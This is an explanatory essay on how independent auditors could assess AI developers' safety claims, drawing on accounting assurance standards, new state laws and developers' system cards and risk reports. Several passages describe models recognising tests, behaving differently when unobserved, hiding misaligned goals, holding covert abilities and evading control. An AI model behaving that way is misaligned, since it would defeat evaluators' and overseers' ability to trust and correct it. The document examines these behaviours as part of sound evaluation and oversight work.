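# Auditing predictions and judgments in frontier AI safety frameworks

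## What assurance is, and why safety claims are hard to assure

Assurance is the work of an independent professional who examines someone else's claim and reports how far other people can rely on it. The most familiar example is the audit of a company's yearly accounts. During 2026, the White House, Illinois lawmakers and several of the largest AI companies called for something similar for the safety of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The developers of these models already publish policies on how they will handle dangerous abilities, and then assert that they have met them. Outsiders can do little to check such an assertion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publishing more information would not fix this, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

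### The parts of an engagement

Auditors call a single job an engagement. Suppose a developer claims that its new model falls below the level of biological skill at which its own policy requires stronger protection. The developer is responsible for the claim, and the auditor, who must be independent of the developer, examines it. Here, "auditor" covers accounting firms as well as the nonprofits and specialist companies that test AI models. The users are the people who will act on the result, such as regulators, customers, insurers or the developer's own board. The criteria are the stated standards for judging the claim, in this case the policy's definition of that level of skill. The evidence is whatever the auditor gathers to check the claim against the criteria, such as test results, computer logs, interviews and the auditor's own tests. At the end, the auditor writes a report for the users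 with its conclusion, what it examined and the criteria it used.

A favourable report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, does the testing and reports good results. If the major risks fell outside that scope, customers might take the findings as an endorsement of the whole system. If the evaluator also helped design the controls under review, customers have reason to doubt the findings. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would presumably gain from strict entry rules for the industry, but both problems would exist without that interest.

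### Reasonable and limited assurance

Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, which the auditor reports as a positive opinion. In the yearly audit of a large company, for example, the auditor writes to the company's banks to confirm the balances, watches staff count the stock, checks a sample of invoices against deliveries, and then states that in the auditor's opinion the accounts give a fair picture. A clever fraud can still get past these checks, so the confidence is not absolute.

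Limited assurance gives lower confidence than a full audit and takes less work. For example, when an auditor reviews a company's half-year figures, they mostly ask the finance staff questions, compare the numbers with last year's and follow up on anything odd. The auditor then reports in negative form, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figures are wrong. How much that statement is worth depends on how hard the auditor looked.

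The level of assurance describes the auditor's confidence, not the quality of what is being audited. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and decisions. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,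 a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

At the core of a framework is the developer's promise to have stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of dangerous ability. Safeguards are anything that makes harm less likely, including refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and security against theft of the model. For example, a developer might commit to test every new model for skill in biology and to withhold any model that scores above a set level until filters and monitoring are ready. A developer that says it has kept its promise is making several quite different kinds of claim.

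An auditor can check the claim "We ran the evaluation before release" much as they would check a payment, because it concerns a past event that left evidence. They can compare the dates on the test logs with the release date, confirm that the tested model is the one customers received, and rerun some of the tests. Someone may have doctored the logs, but financial auditors face that risk too.

A developer's claim that its safeguards will keep a model from helping anyone build a weapon over the next year is a prediction. Because the year has not happened yet, an auditor can only examine the reasons for expecting the safeguards to work: how they did against test attacks, how skilled and patient the developer assumes real attackers to be, and how quickly staff would notice a failure. Accountants face the same difficulty with financial forecasts and have rules for it.

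"The safeguards are sufficient" is also a value judgment. Two experts with the same facts can disagree about it, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable and who gets to decide. An auditor has no criteria until someone writes this down. Frameworks include some of it, but developers write them. Even under the Illinois Act, large developers define the thresholds for their own models.

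The claim that a model is below a threshold is only partly a measurement. Testers measure the model's score, but they have to infer whether it shows the most the model can do. That inference depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. A model can look harmless because nobody gave it the right tools or phrased the question well. If the developer means that the model will still be below the threshold in six months, after thousands of outside users have tried it, the claim is also a prediction.

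People who test AI models openly acknowledge the limits of their results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. This problem has no real counterpart in accounting, because a ledger doesn't change when an auditor is present.

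The evidence still has value. Mallen also told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not doing so to pursue a longer-term goal. Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has.

Some of the weakness comes from haste. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but that it got four. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that 20 business days or more are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit in the field, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

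More time would clearly improve the evidence, but it is less clear by how much. For financial accounts, limited and reasonable assurance differ largely in the amount of work done, so an auditor can usually move from one to the other by spending more weeks. A prediction about what people will get a model to do months from now may stay uncertain however long the auditor works on it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them fails.

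### Who is asking for audits

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits by law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares three states and reports that neither California nor New York requires them. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers bring in third-party evaluators. The Illinois requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents,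 though the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The Act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Auditors can check most of this, such as whether the company published a framework, followed it, updated it yearly and put senior people in charge. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and exempts any statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances". On a plain reading, an audit of compliance with the whole section covers that rule too, so an auditor may have to decide whether a developer's assurance that the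 risk was low was reasonable at the time. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results, which sounds like a positive opinion, but the Illinois General Assembly named no level of assurance and referred only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The White House accord covers more of the industry but is voluntary. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The external party is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

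Whether a company's controls work as intended is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a filter that blocks everything its designers meant it to block passes, even if it should block more. Auditors can answer this question because they routinely test whether controls work as designed. The signatories left nearly everything else open. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. By November Desai was complaining that it also does not define who may do the work or what independence means, so two companies could both keep the promise through assessments of very different rigour.

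Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to bring evaluators inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in a September essay, and Anthropic described the first arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, talk to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic conceded in the same post that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI's pledge is vaguer. The news agency ANI reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, but around the end of that month NPR described him only as interested.

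In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has already reviewed several of the company's risk reports, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated story that draws on Reuters reporting, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on the lowest of three planned tiers, which now includes SecureBio, need approval to publish. Earlier the same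 week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

So METR will report on risk itself, a broader subject than controls or compliance that involves many predictions and judgments. This arrangement also has the fewest outside rules. The companies choose their reviewers, and Accenture separately works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, a conflict that neither company's press release mentioned, according to NPR. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares a market in AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when banks paid for their ratings and could go to a more compliant agency if they disliked one. Scholl is criticizing a proposal for government-licensed verifiers, but the worry applies at least as much where nobody issues licences.

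Neither the Act nor the accord specifies how confident an auditor must be. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, "limited assurance", an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system, mostly from the outside, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. Some professions would not call this an audit. AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months at least. The auditor gets a partial view of the model's internals, interviews staff, repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks most or all of its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AAL-3, "high assurance", is a multiyear engagement with full access and continuous monitoring. AAL-4, "very high assurance", is meant to be reliable even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor, and involves hardware checks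 and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As of January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their rough cost estimates range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year at the top of the scale.

They also give a sample conclusion for each level. The one for AAL-1 is negative: in three weeks the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. From AAL-2 upward, the samples are positive and concern what the company did. In these, the auditors confirm that the company followed its release procedure, has no undisclosed large training runs, and complied with agreed restrictions on modifying its models. Only the AAL-1 sample concerns what a model can do, and no sample at any level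 concludes that a set of safeguards is sufficient.

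## Restating a safety claim so that it can be examined

A developer's safety claim is usually a sentence or two written by people who already know what they mean. The auditor's first task is to break the claim into its parts. Some will be matters of record, and others will be points on which two competent people could continue to disagree.

### The five parts of a claim

A typical claim has five parts. Facts are recorded details of what the developer did or set up, such as which version of the model it tested and which filters were running. Measurements are the numerical test results, with their margins of error. Assumptions are whatever else must be true for those results to apply in the real world, for example that the testers were as persistent as a real attacker would be. The criterion is the threshold that the developer compares all this with. The conclusion is the developer's statement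 about whether the model falls above or below that threshold.

The parts of a safety claim go wrong in different ways. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy changes, and the October 2024 entry reviews the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late by its own rules, which anyone with the dates could have found. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. Anthropic believed there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models, but neither the dates nor any other record can confirm that belief.

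Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, contains a current claim that can serve as an example. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), defines both thresholds in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing novel weapons.

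The CB-1 verdict is precautionary. If Anthropic is wrong, the model has stronger safeguards than it needs, so an auditor would spend little time on whether the model has the ability and more on whether the safeguards are running. The CB-2 verdict favours the developer, so it needs the full split.

The facts are that Anthropic ran a set of evaluations before release and shipped the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The measurements are the test scores, but the card's summary interprets them instead of listing them, stating that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. An auditor would ask for the scores and ask how large a gap counts as modest.

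Anthropic makes at least three assumptions here. It assumes that the weaknesses seen in tests would also limit a well-funded team using the model in earnest, and that its testers got as much out of the model as such a team could. It also assumes that it was right about Mythos 5.1, because its judgment of Opus 5.5 relies on a comparison with that model. Anthropic expressed some uncertainty about that earlier judgment in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. That uncertainty carries over to Opus 5.5, and an auditor who looked only at the newer model's tests would miss it.

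Anthropic makes the criterion more exact in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, and the weapons have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This definition is specific enough to audit, though it leaves open how reliably the team would have to succeed.

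### "Low" and "cannot rule out"

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as "low". The card refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning, which is set out in eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that Anthropic has failed to detect.

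Numbering the claims helps an auditor, who can then split each one in turn. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the particular training these models had, and its assessment of their behaviour. It rates the problem "unlikely" based on two of these arguments and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, so the stronger wording has to come from combining them. Suppose two arguments each have a one in five chance of missing the problem. Both miss it one time in 25 if they fail independently, but the chance stays near one in five if a model that hides its aims well would defeat both. The overall rating therefore depends on how far the four arguments share the same weaknesses, and an auditor would record that as a separate assumption.

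Anthropic lists four limitations of this analysis. Models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognize tests more often than it believes, and some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each limitation describes how an assumption could be wrong, so an auditor can start from this list. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is harder to audit. It means Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong, and it is hard to see what record or test would show that.

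The conclusion that the risk is low also does not quite fit the criterion. For misaligned systems, the Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. "Low" describes the amount of risk, while "strong" describes the quality of the argument, and even a weak argument can conclude that a risk is low. The auditor has to ask Anthropic which it is asserting.

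OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Models at High need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and models at Critical also need them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased, had reached the Critical level.

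That statement has a criterion but no conclusion about the model. It describes the state of OpenAI's evidence and would be true of almost any capable model that OpenAI had tested too little, so an auditor who confirmed it would tell users almost nothing. The useful claim is about what OpenAI did in response to the doubt: whether it gave Astra the protection required for a Critical model, from what date, and for which internal uses. An auditor could check most of that claim against records, and only "sufficiently minimize" would still lack a defined threshold.

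### The future and the hidden present

The claims "the model will stay below the threshold until spring" and "the model is below the threshold" can rest on the same test results but be wrong in different ways. The first is a prediction, and anyone can check it in spring if the auditor records the date, the threshold and the method of measurement.

The present-tense claim is about the most this model could already do for the right user, which nobody can observe directly. A tester can disprove the claim by getting the model to complete the dangerous task, but even if every tester fails, the claim may still be false, because the next tester may have a better idea. Waiting doesn't settle it either, since people may never try hard enough, or may succeed without telling anyone.

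In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, the blogger thezvi rejected Anthropic's use of failures in long experiments as evidence of limited ability. The model had sat idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000, and he argued that no smart user would have allowed this. He thinks a model should be judged by what a smart user can elicit from it. That seems right about the risk, but an auditor can't use it as a criterion because there is always a smarter user. An auditor can examine the claim once the developer specifies the user's skill, tools, budget and number of weeks. The tests can then support, at most, the weaker claim that the model is below the threshold for a team like the one specified.

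Some criteria mix the two kinds of claim. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The acceleration test is met if Anthropic will "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, so a year at twice the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic rewrote an earlier version of the test after readers pointed out that its wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, a much lower bar.

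The phrase "or expect" mattered on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, although it had not observed this in current models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both claims can be true. An auditor would need to assess them separately, using forecasts and trend data for the company's research as a whole and test results for the model.

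Attributing progress to automation is also difficult because Anthropic has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI doing the research, while its staff and computing power were also growing. Neither better tests nor more time will make that counterfactual observable. The CB-2 definition also depends on a counterfactual, since it compares today's teams with teams that have only the models of 2023. Testers can sometimes approximate a counterfactual by giving a model to one group and withholding it from another, but nobody can run that experiment on the pace of a whole company's research.

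A prediction can be quite easy to examine if its author specifies it well. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. It specified a target date of January 1, 2027, a type of safeguard, a way of comparing the results, and its own level of confidence ("moderate"). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April 20 and September 11. An auditor could rerun much of that comparison. This goal was convenient to audit, though, because it concerned the company's own work and a known group of people, whereas predictions about safeguards usually concern attackers the company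 has never met.

### Whether a word can serve as a criterion

ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the auditing profession's general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. It requires an auditor to decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting an engagement. Suitable criteria have five characteristics. Relevant criteria produce information that helps users make decisions. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Reliable criteria let different auditors in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. Neutral criteria produce information free from bias, and understandable criteria produce information that users can follow. Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria.

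The words "sufficient", "low" and "acceptable" are relevant because a regulator or a customer wants to know whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether the risk is acceptable.

Reliability is poor because two auditors with the same file could reach different verdicts. Anthropic concedes in its policy that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and gives this as a reason for having third parties judge the arguments. An outside judge would settle who decides, but without a written standard, two such judges could still reach opposite answers.

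The claim that risk is low is incomplete because it doesn't state what period it covers, or whether the risk is low for this model alone or compared with a world where competitors sell something similar. Anthropic's policy addresses the second omission by requiring an estimate of absolute risk after safeguards, and extra analysis whenever the company relies on the argument that its models add little to the risk others already impose. An auditor should include such details in the restated claim, since few readers of a system card's summary will look them up.

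Readers may find a claim understandable but supply their own meaning for its terms. Someone who knows the California or Illinois statutes might assume that "catastrophic" refers to the statutory cut-off of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic states in a footnote to its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It handles the statutory meaning in separate compliance documents. A "low" rating under the policy therefore gives readers little information about the risk of an incident that kills 60 people.

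Neutrality is a concern because the developer chooses the terms of its safety claims, applies them and can change them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither arrangement is necessarily dishonest, but an auditor would want to know whether the developer set the threshold for each claim before or after seeing the results.

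In July 2026 Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". By September it rated Opus 5.5 "low". Readers can tell that the company judged the risk to be higher, but unless each word has a range attached, they can't tell whether the estimate rose by a fifth or by a factor of ten. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was even vaguer in places. It let the company release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Where the required safeguards weren't ready, the company promised to bring interim risk down to "acceptable levels".

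Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so auditors can't get around a vague criterion by offering less assurance. For example, they can't make up for the vague claim that "the safeguards are sufficient" by concluding only that "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the safeguards are insufficient". That conclusion is meaningless if nobody has said what would make safeguards insufficient.

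The usual way to make a safety claim examinable is to replace its vague word with something countable. "The filters blocked at least a stated share of a stated set of attacks" is reliable, neutral enough and easy to understand, but it is less relevant because no user's decision really depends on that set of attacks. A developer could meet the new threshold and still have poor safeguards, so the auditor has to make sure that the developer doesn't use the old word to describe the restated claim.

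### Auditing against the line and auditing the line

An auditor who reports on conformity checks whether the developer met its own criterion. Judging whether the criterion is a good one requires different evidence and probably different people. For example, an auditor can check conformity with "less than twofold" using test data and statistics. Deciding whether twofold is the right threshold requires a view on how many more people would attempt an attack, how much harm each could do, and how much risk the public should bear in return for the model's benefits.

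The five characteristics don't remove the gap. A threshold at tenfold would be just as reliable, neutral and understandable as one at twofold, and a good deal more dangerous. A criterion is suitable if an auditor can apply it, so a clean opinion doesn't mean the criterion is strict.

Anthropic's policy separates checks on procedure from reviews of substance. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separately, outside experts may review its Risk Reports and comment on the strength of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and any points of disagreement. Full external review becomes mandatory when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Anthropic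 must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever one is requested by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. The expert review comes closer to what the public wants to know, but it resembles academic peer review more than assurance because the reviewers apply their own standards.

Readers can easily mistake external testing for a check that a model complies with a safety threshold. Anthropic says in the Opus 5.5 card that the model remains far from replacing its research staff and that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". METR (2026) tested the model's research ability for that card, using five tasks and ten business days of API access. It asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or would now do so. It also stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance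 with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's and METR's statements are both accurate, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think that an outsider had checked the threshold.

An auditor giving an opinion on conformity also has to name the version of the criterion used. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. A model that falls short of the new threshold may have met the old one. If the auditor reports only that a model is "below the threshold", a customer comparing the report with last year's may mistake a change in the threshold for a change in the models.

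### When an opinion misleads in law

Developers often phrase safety claims as beliefs, such as "we believe the risk is low". US securities law has rules for when a statement of belief is misleading, and the leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable if the registration statement for its shares contains an untrue statement of material fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

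The Court held that an opinion is an untrue statement of fact if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact, as in "we believe our product is the best because we own a patent that nobody else has", said by a company with no such patent. A sincere opinion is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the Court held that it can mislead through what it omits, because investors reasonably assume that the company had some proper basis for it. If a company says that its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagrees, leaving that out may create liability. Leaving out a few known facts that point the other way is not enough, since investors understand that opinions come from weighing mixed evidence.

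For a developer, this means that "we believe our safeguards are adequate" also implies something about how it formed that belief. If it never tested the safeguards against a serious attacker, or left out its own red team's report that they had failed, it could have a problem even if it sincerely believed what it wrote. This became a practical concern in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes the prospectus, in which the company warned investors that "there can be no assurance" that its safeguards will prove adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities need restricting. Such warnings give a company some protection, but it is limited. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as something that could happen may mislead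 when it has already happened.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives predictions extra protection through a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements by companies that already report to the securities regulator. Private plaintiffs lose if the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so the safe harbor does not cover Anthropic's prospectus, though it could cover predictions the company makes as a listed firm. It can also cover an outside reviewer whom the company retains, to the extent that the reviewer's report assesses a forward-looking statement. A court would have to decide whether a prediction about misuse of a model counts as forward-looking under the Act, whose definition is mostly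 about finances and business plans.

The safe harbor gives a developer a legal reason to separate claims about the present from predictions. In 2008, in litigation against the equipment maker Tellabs, a federal appeals court held that the safe harbor does not protect the part of a mixed statement that refers to the present. If a developer said "Our model is below the threshold and will stay there," the safe harbor would protect at most the second half.

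California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies whether or not a developer has shareholders. It prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks. Like the Illinois Act, it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so the exemption doesn't cover an honest but careless assurance or a reasonable-sounding one that its author disbelieved. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

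These rules concern what the developer believed, what it did to find out, and what it knew but didn't disclose, rather than whether the prediction came true. The developer's beliefs, actions and omissions are facts about the past, so an auditor can look for them in test logs, emails and minutes even when the prediction can't be checked.

### An invented example

Larkfield, an invented company, sells access to a general-purpose model. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards once the model gives novices at least twice the success rate that they would have with internet access alone, on a defined biology task. The task is harmless but draws on some of the skills that making a dangerous agent would require. Larkfield has run a trial in which it assigned volunteers at random to work with the model or with the internet only. If p(model) and p(internet) are the shares of each group that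 complete the task, the framework's line is at

R = p(model) / p(internet) = 2.

Larkfield then publishes a claim that its model is below the line, that the model will stay there for six months, and that its safeguards are sufficient. An auditor might begin like this.

| Part | "Below the line" | "Will stay below it for six months" | "Safeguards are sufficient" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Who took part, how Larkfield assigned them, which model version they used | What Larkfield has changed since the trial, and what it plans to change | Which filters and monitoring are running, on which products, since when |
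| Measurements | Each group's success rate, and R with its margin of error | R for earlier models, and how fast it rose | Share of test attacks that got through, and how long staff took to respond |
| Assumptions | Volunteers got as much from the model as a determined novice would; the task stands in for the dangerous one | No new tool or prompting method pushes R to 2 | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers |
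| Criterion | R below 2 | R below 2 on every day of the period | None in the framework |
| Conclusion | About a present that the trial only samples | About the future | A value judgment |

The trial includes a comparison group, so Larkfield doesn't have to guess how novices would have done without the model. The trial is less useful for checking the other assumptions. The volunteers may have had only a few days with the model, while a determined novice could spend months and exchange advice with others online.

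The second column needs both a date and an event that ends the claim. If Larkfield updates the model in week three, the trial describes a product that Larkfield no longer sells. Larkfield could instead state that R will stay below 2 for six months with this version of the model and these tools, and that it will withdraw the statement if it changes either.

For the safeguards, the auditor has to go back to Larkfield and ask for a threshold. Larkfield should write it, because an auditor who sets the threshold ends up checking their own work. Suppose Larkfield replies that in monthly tests, a hired team of stated skill, working for a stated number of hours, gets complete instructions for no more than a stated share of a fixed list of dangerous requests. The auditor can examine that claim. If Larkfield still wants to use the word "sufficient", it has to say who decided that this share was tolerable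 and why, and the auditor's opinion can cover only whether Larkfield stayed within that share.

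## What the standards on financial forecasts let an auditor say

Splitting a claim into its parts shows an auditor which parts are assumptions about the future, but not what the auditor may say about them. Accountants have long had written rules on this, because companies publish forecasts to attract lenders and investors, who want someone independent to look at the forecasts first. For the same revenue forecast, an American auditor can state a positive opinion that the assumptions are a reasonable basis for it, while an Australian auditor can only report finding no sign that they aren't. An auditor following the international standard will normally report the same as the Australian, although that standard leaves room for the American opinion.

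### A small revenue forecast

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented AI company, plans to sell bonds to the public and puts a forecast of next year's accounts in the offer document. It has 400 business customers, who each pay $30,000 for a calendar year. Its managers expect 90% of them to renew on January 1. They also expect to sign 100 new customers, spread evenly over the year, who on average will pay for half of it. Forecast revenue is therefore

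400 × 0.90 × $30,000 + 100 × $15,000 = $10.8 million + $1.5 million = $12.3 million.

The managers expect their assumptions about the renewal rate, the number of new customers and the price to hold, so these are best-estimate assumptions and the calculation is a forecast. If Larkfield instead worked out what it would earn with a second data centre, supposing a bank lent it the money to build one, the loan would be a hypothetical assumption and the result a projection.

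Larkfield has decent support for its figures. Between 89% and 91% of customers renewed in each of the last three years, 95 new customers signed last year, and most existing customers have already agreed to next year's price.

### The international standard: ISAE 3400

ISAE 3400 is the standard on forecasts and projections in the 2021 handbook of the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). It covers figures. It doesn't apply to predictions made in general or narrative terms, though many of its procedures may suit them, so anyone who uses it on an AI safety claim is working by analogy.

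The auditor needs enough good evidence that the forecast meets four conditions. First, the best-estimate assumptions must be "not unreasonable", and any hypothetical ones must fit the purpose of the document. Second, the company must have calculated its figures properly from the assumptions. Third, it must present the figures properly and disclose every material assumption, marking each as best-estimate or hypothetical. Fourth, it must use the same accounting principles as in its past accounts.

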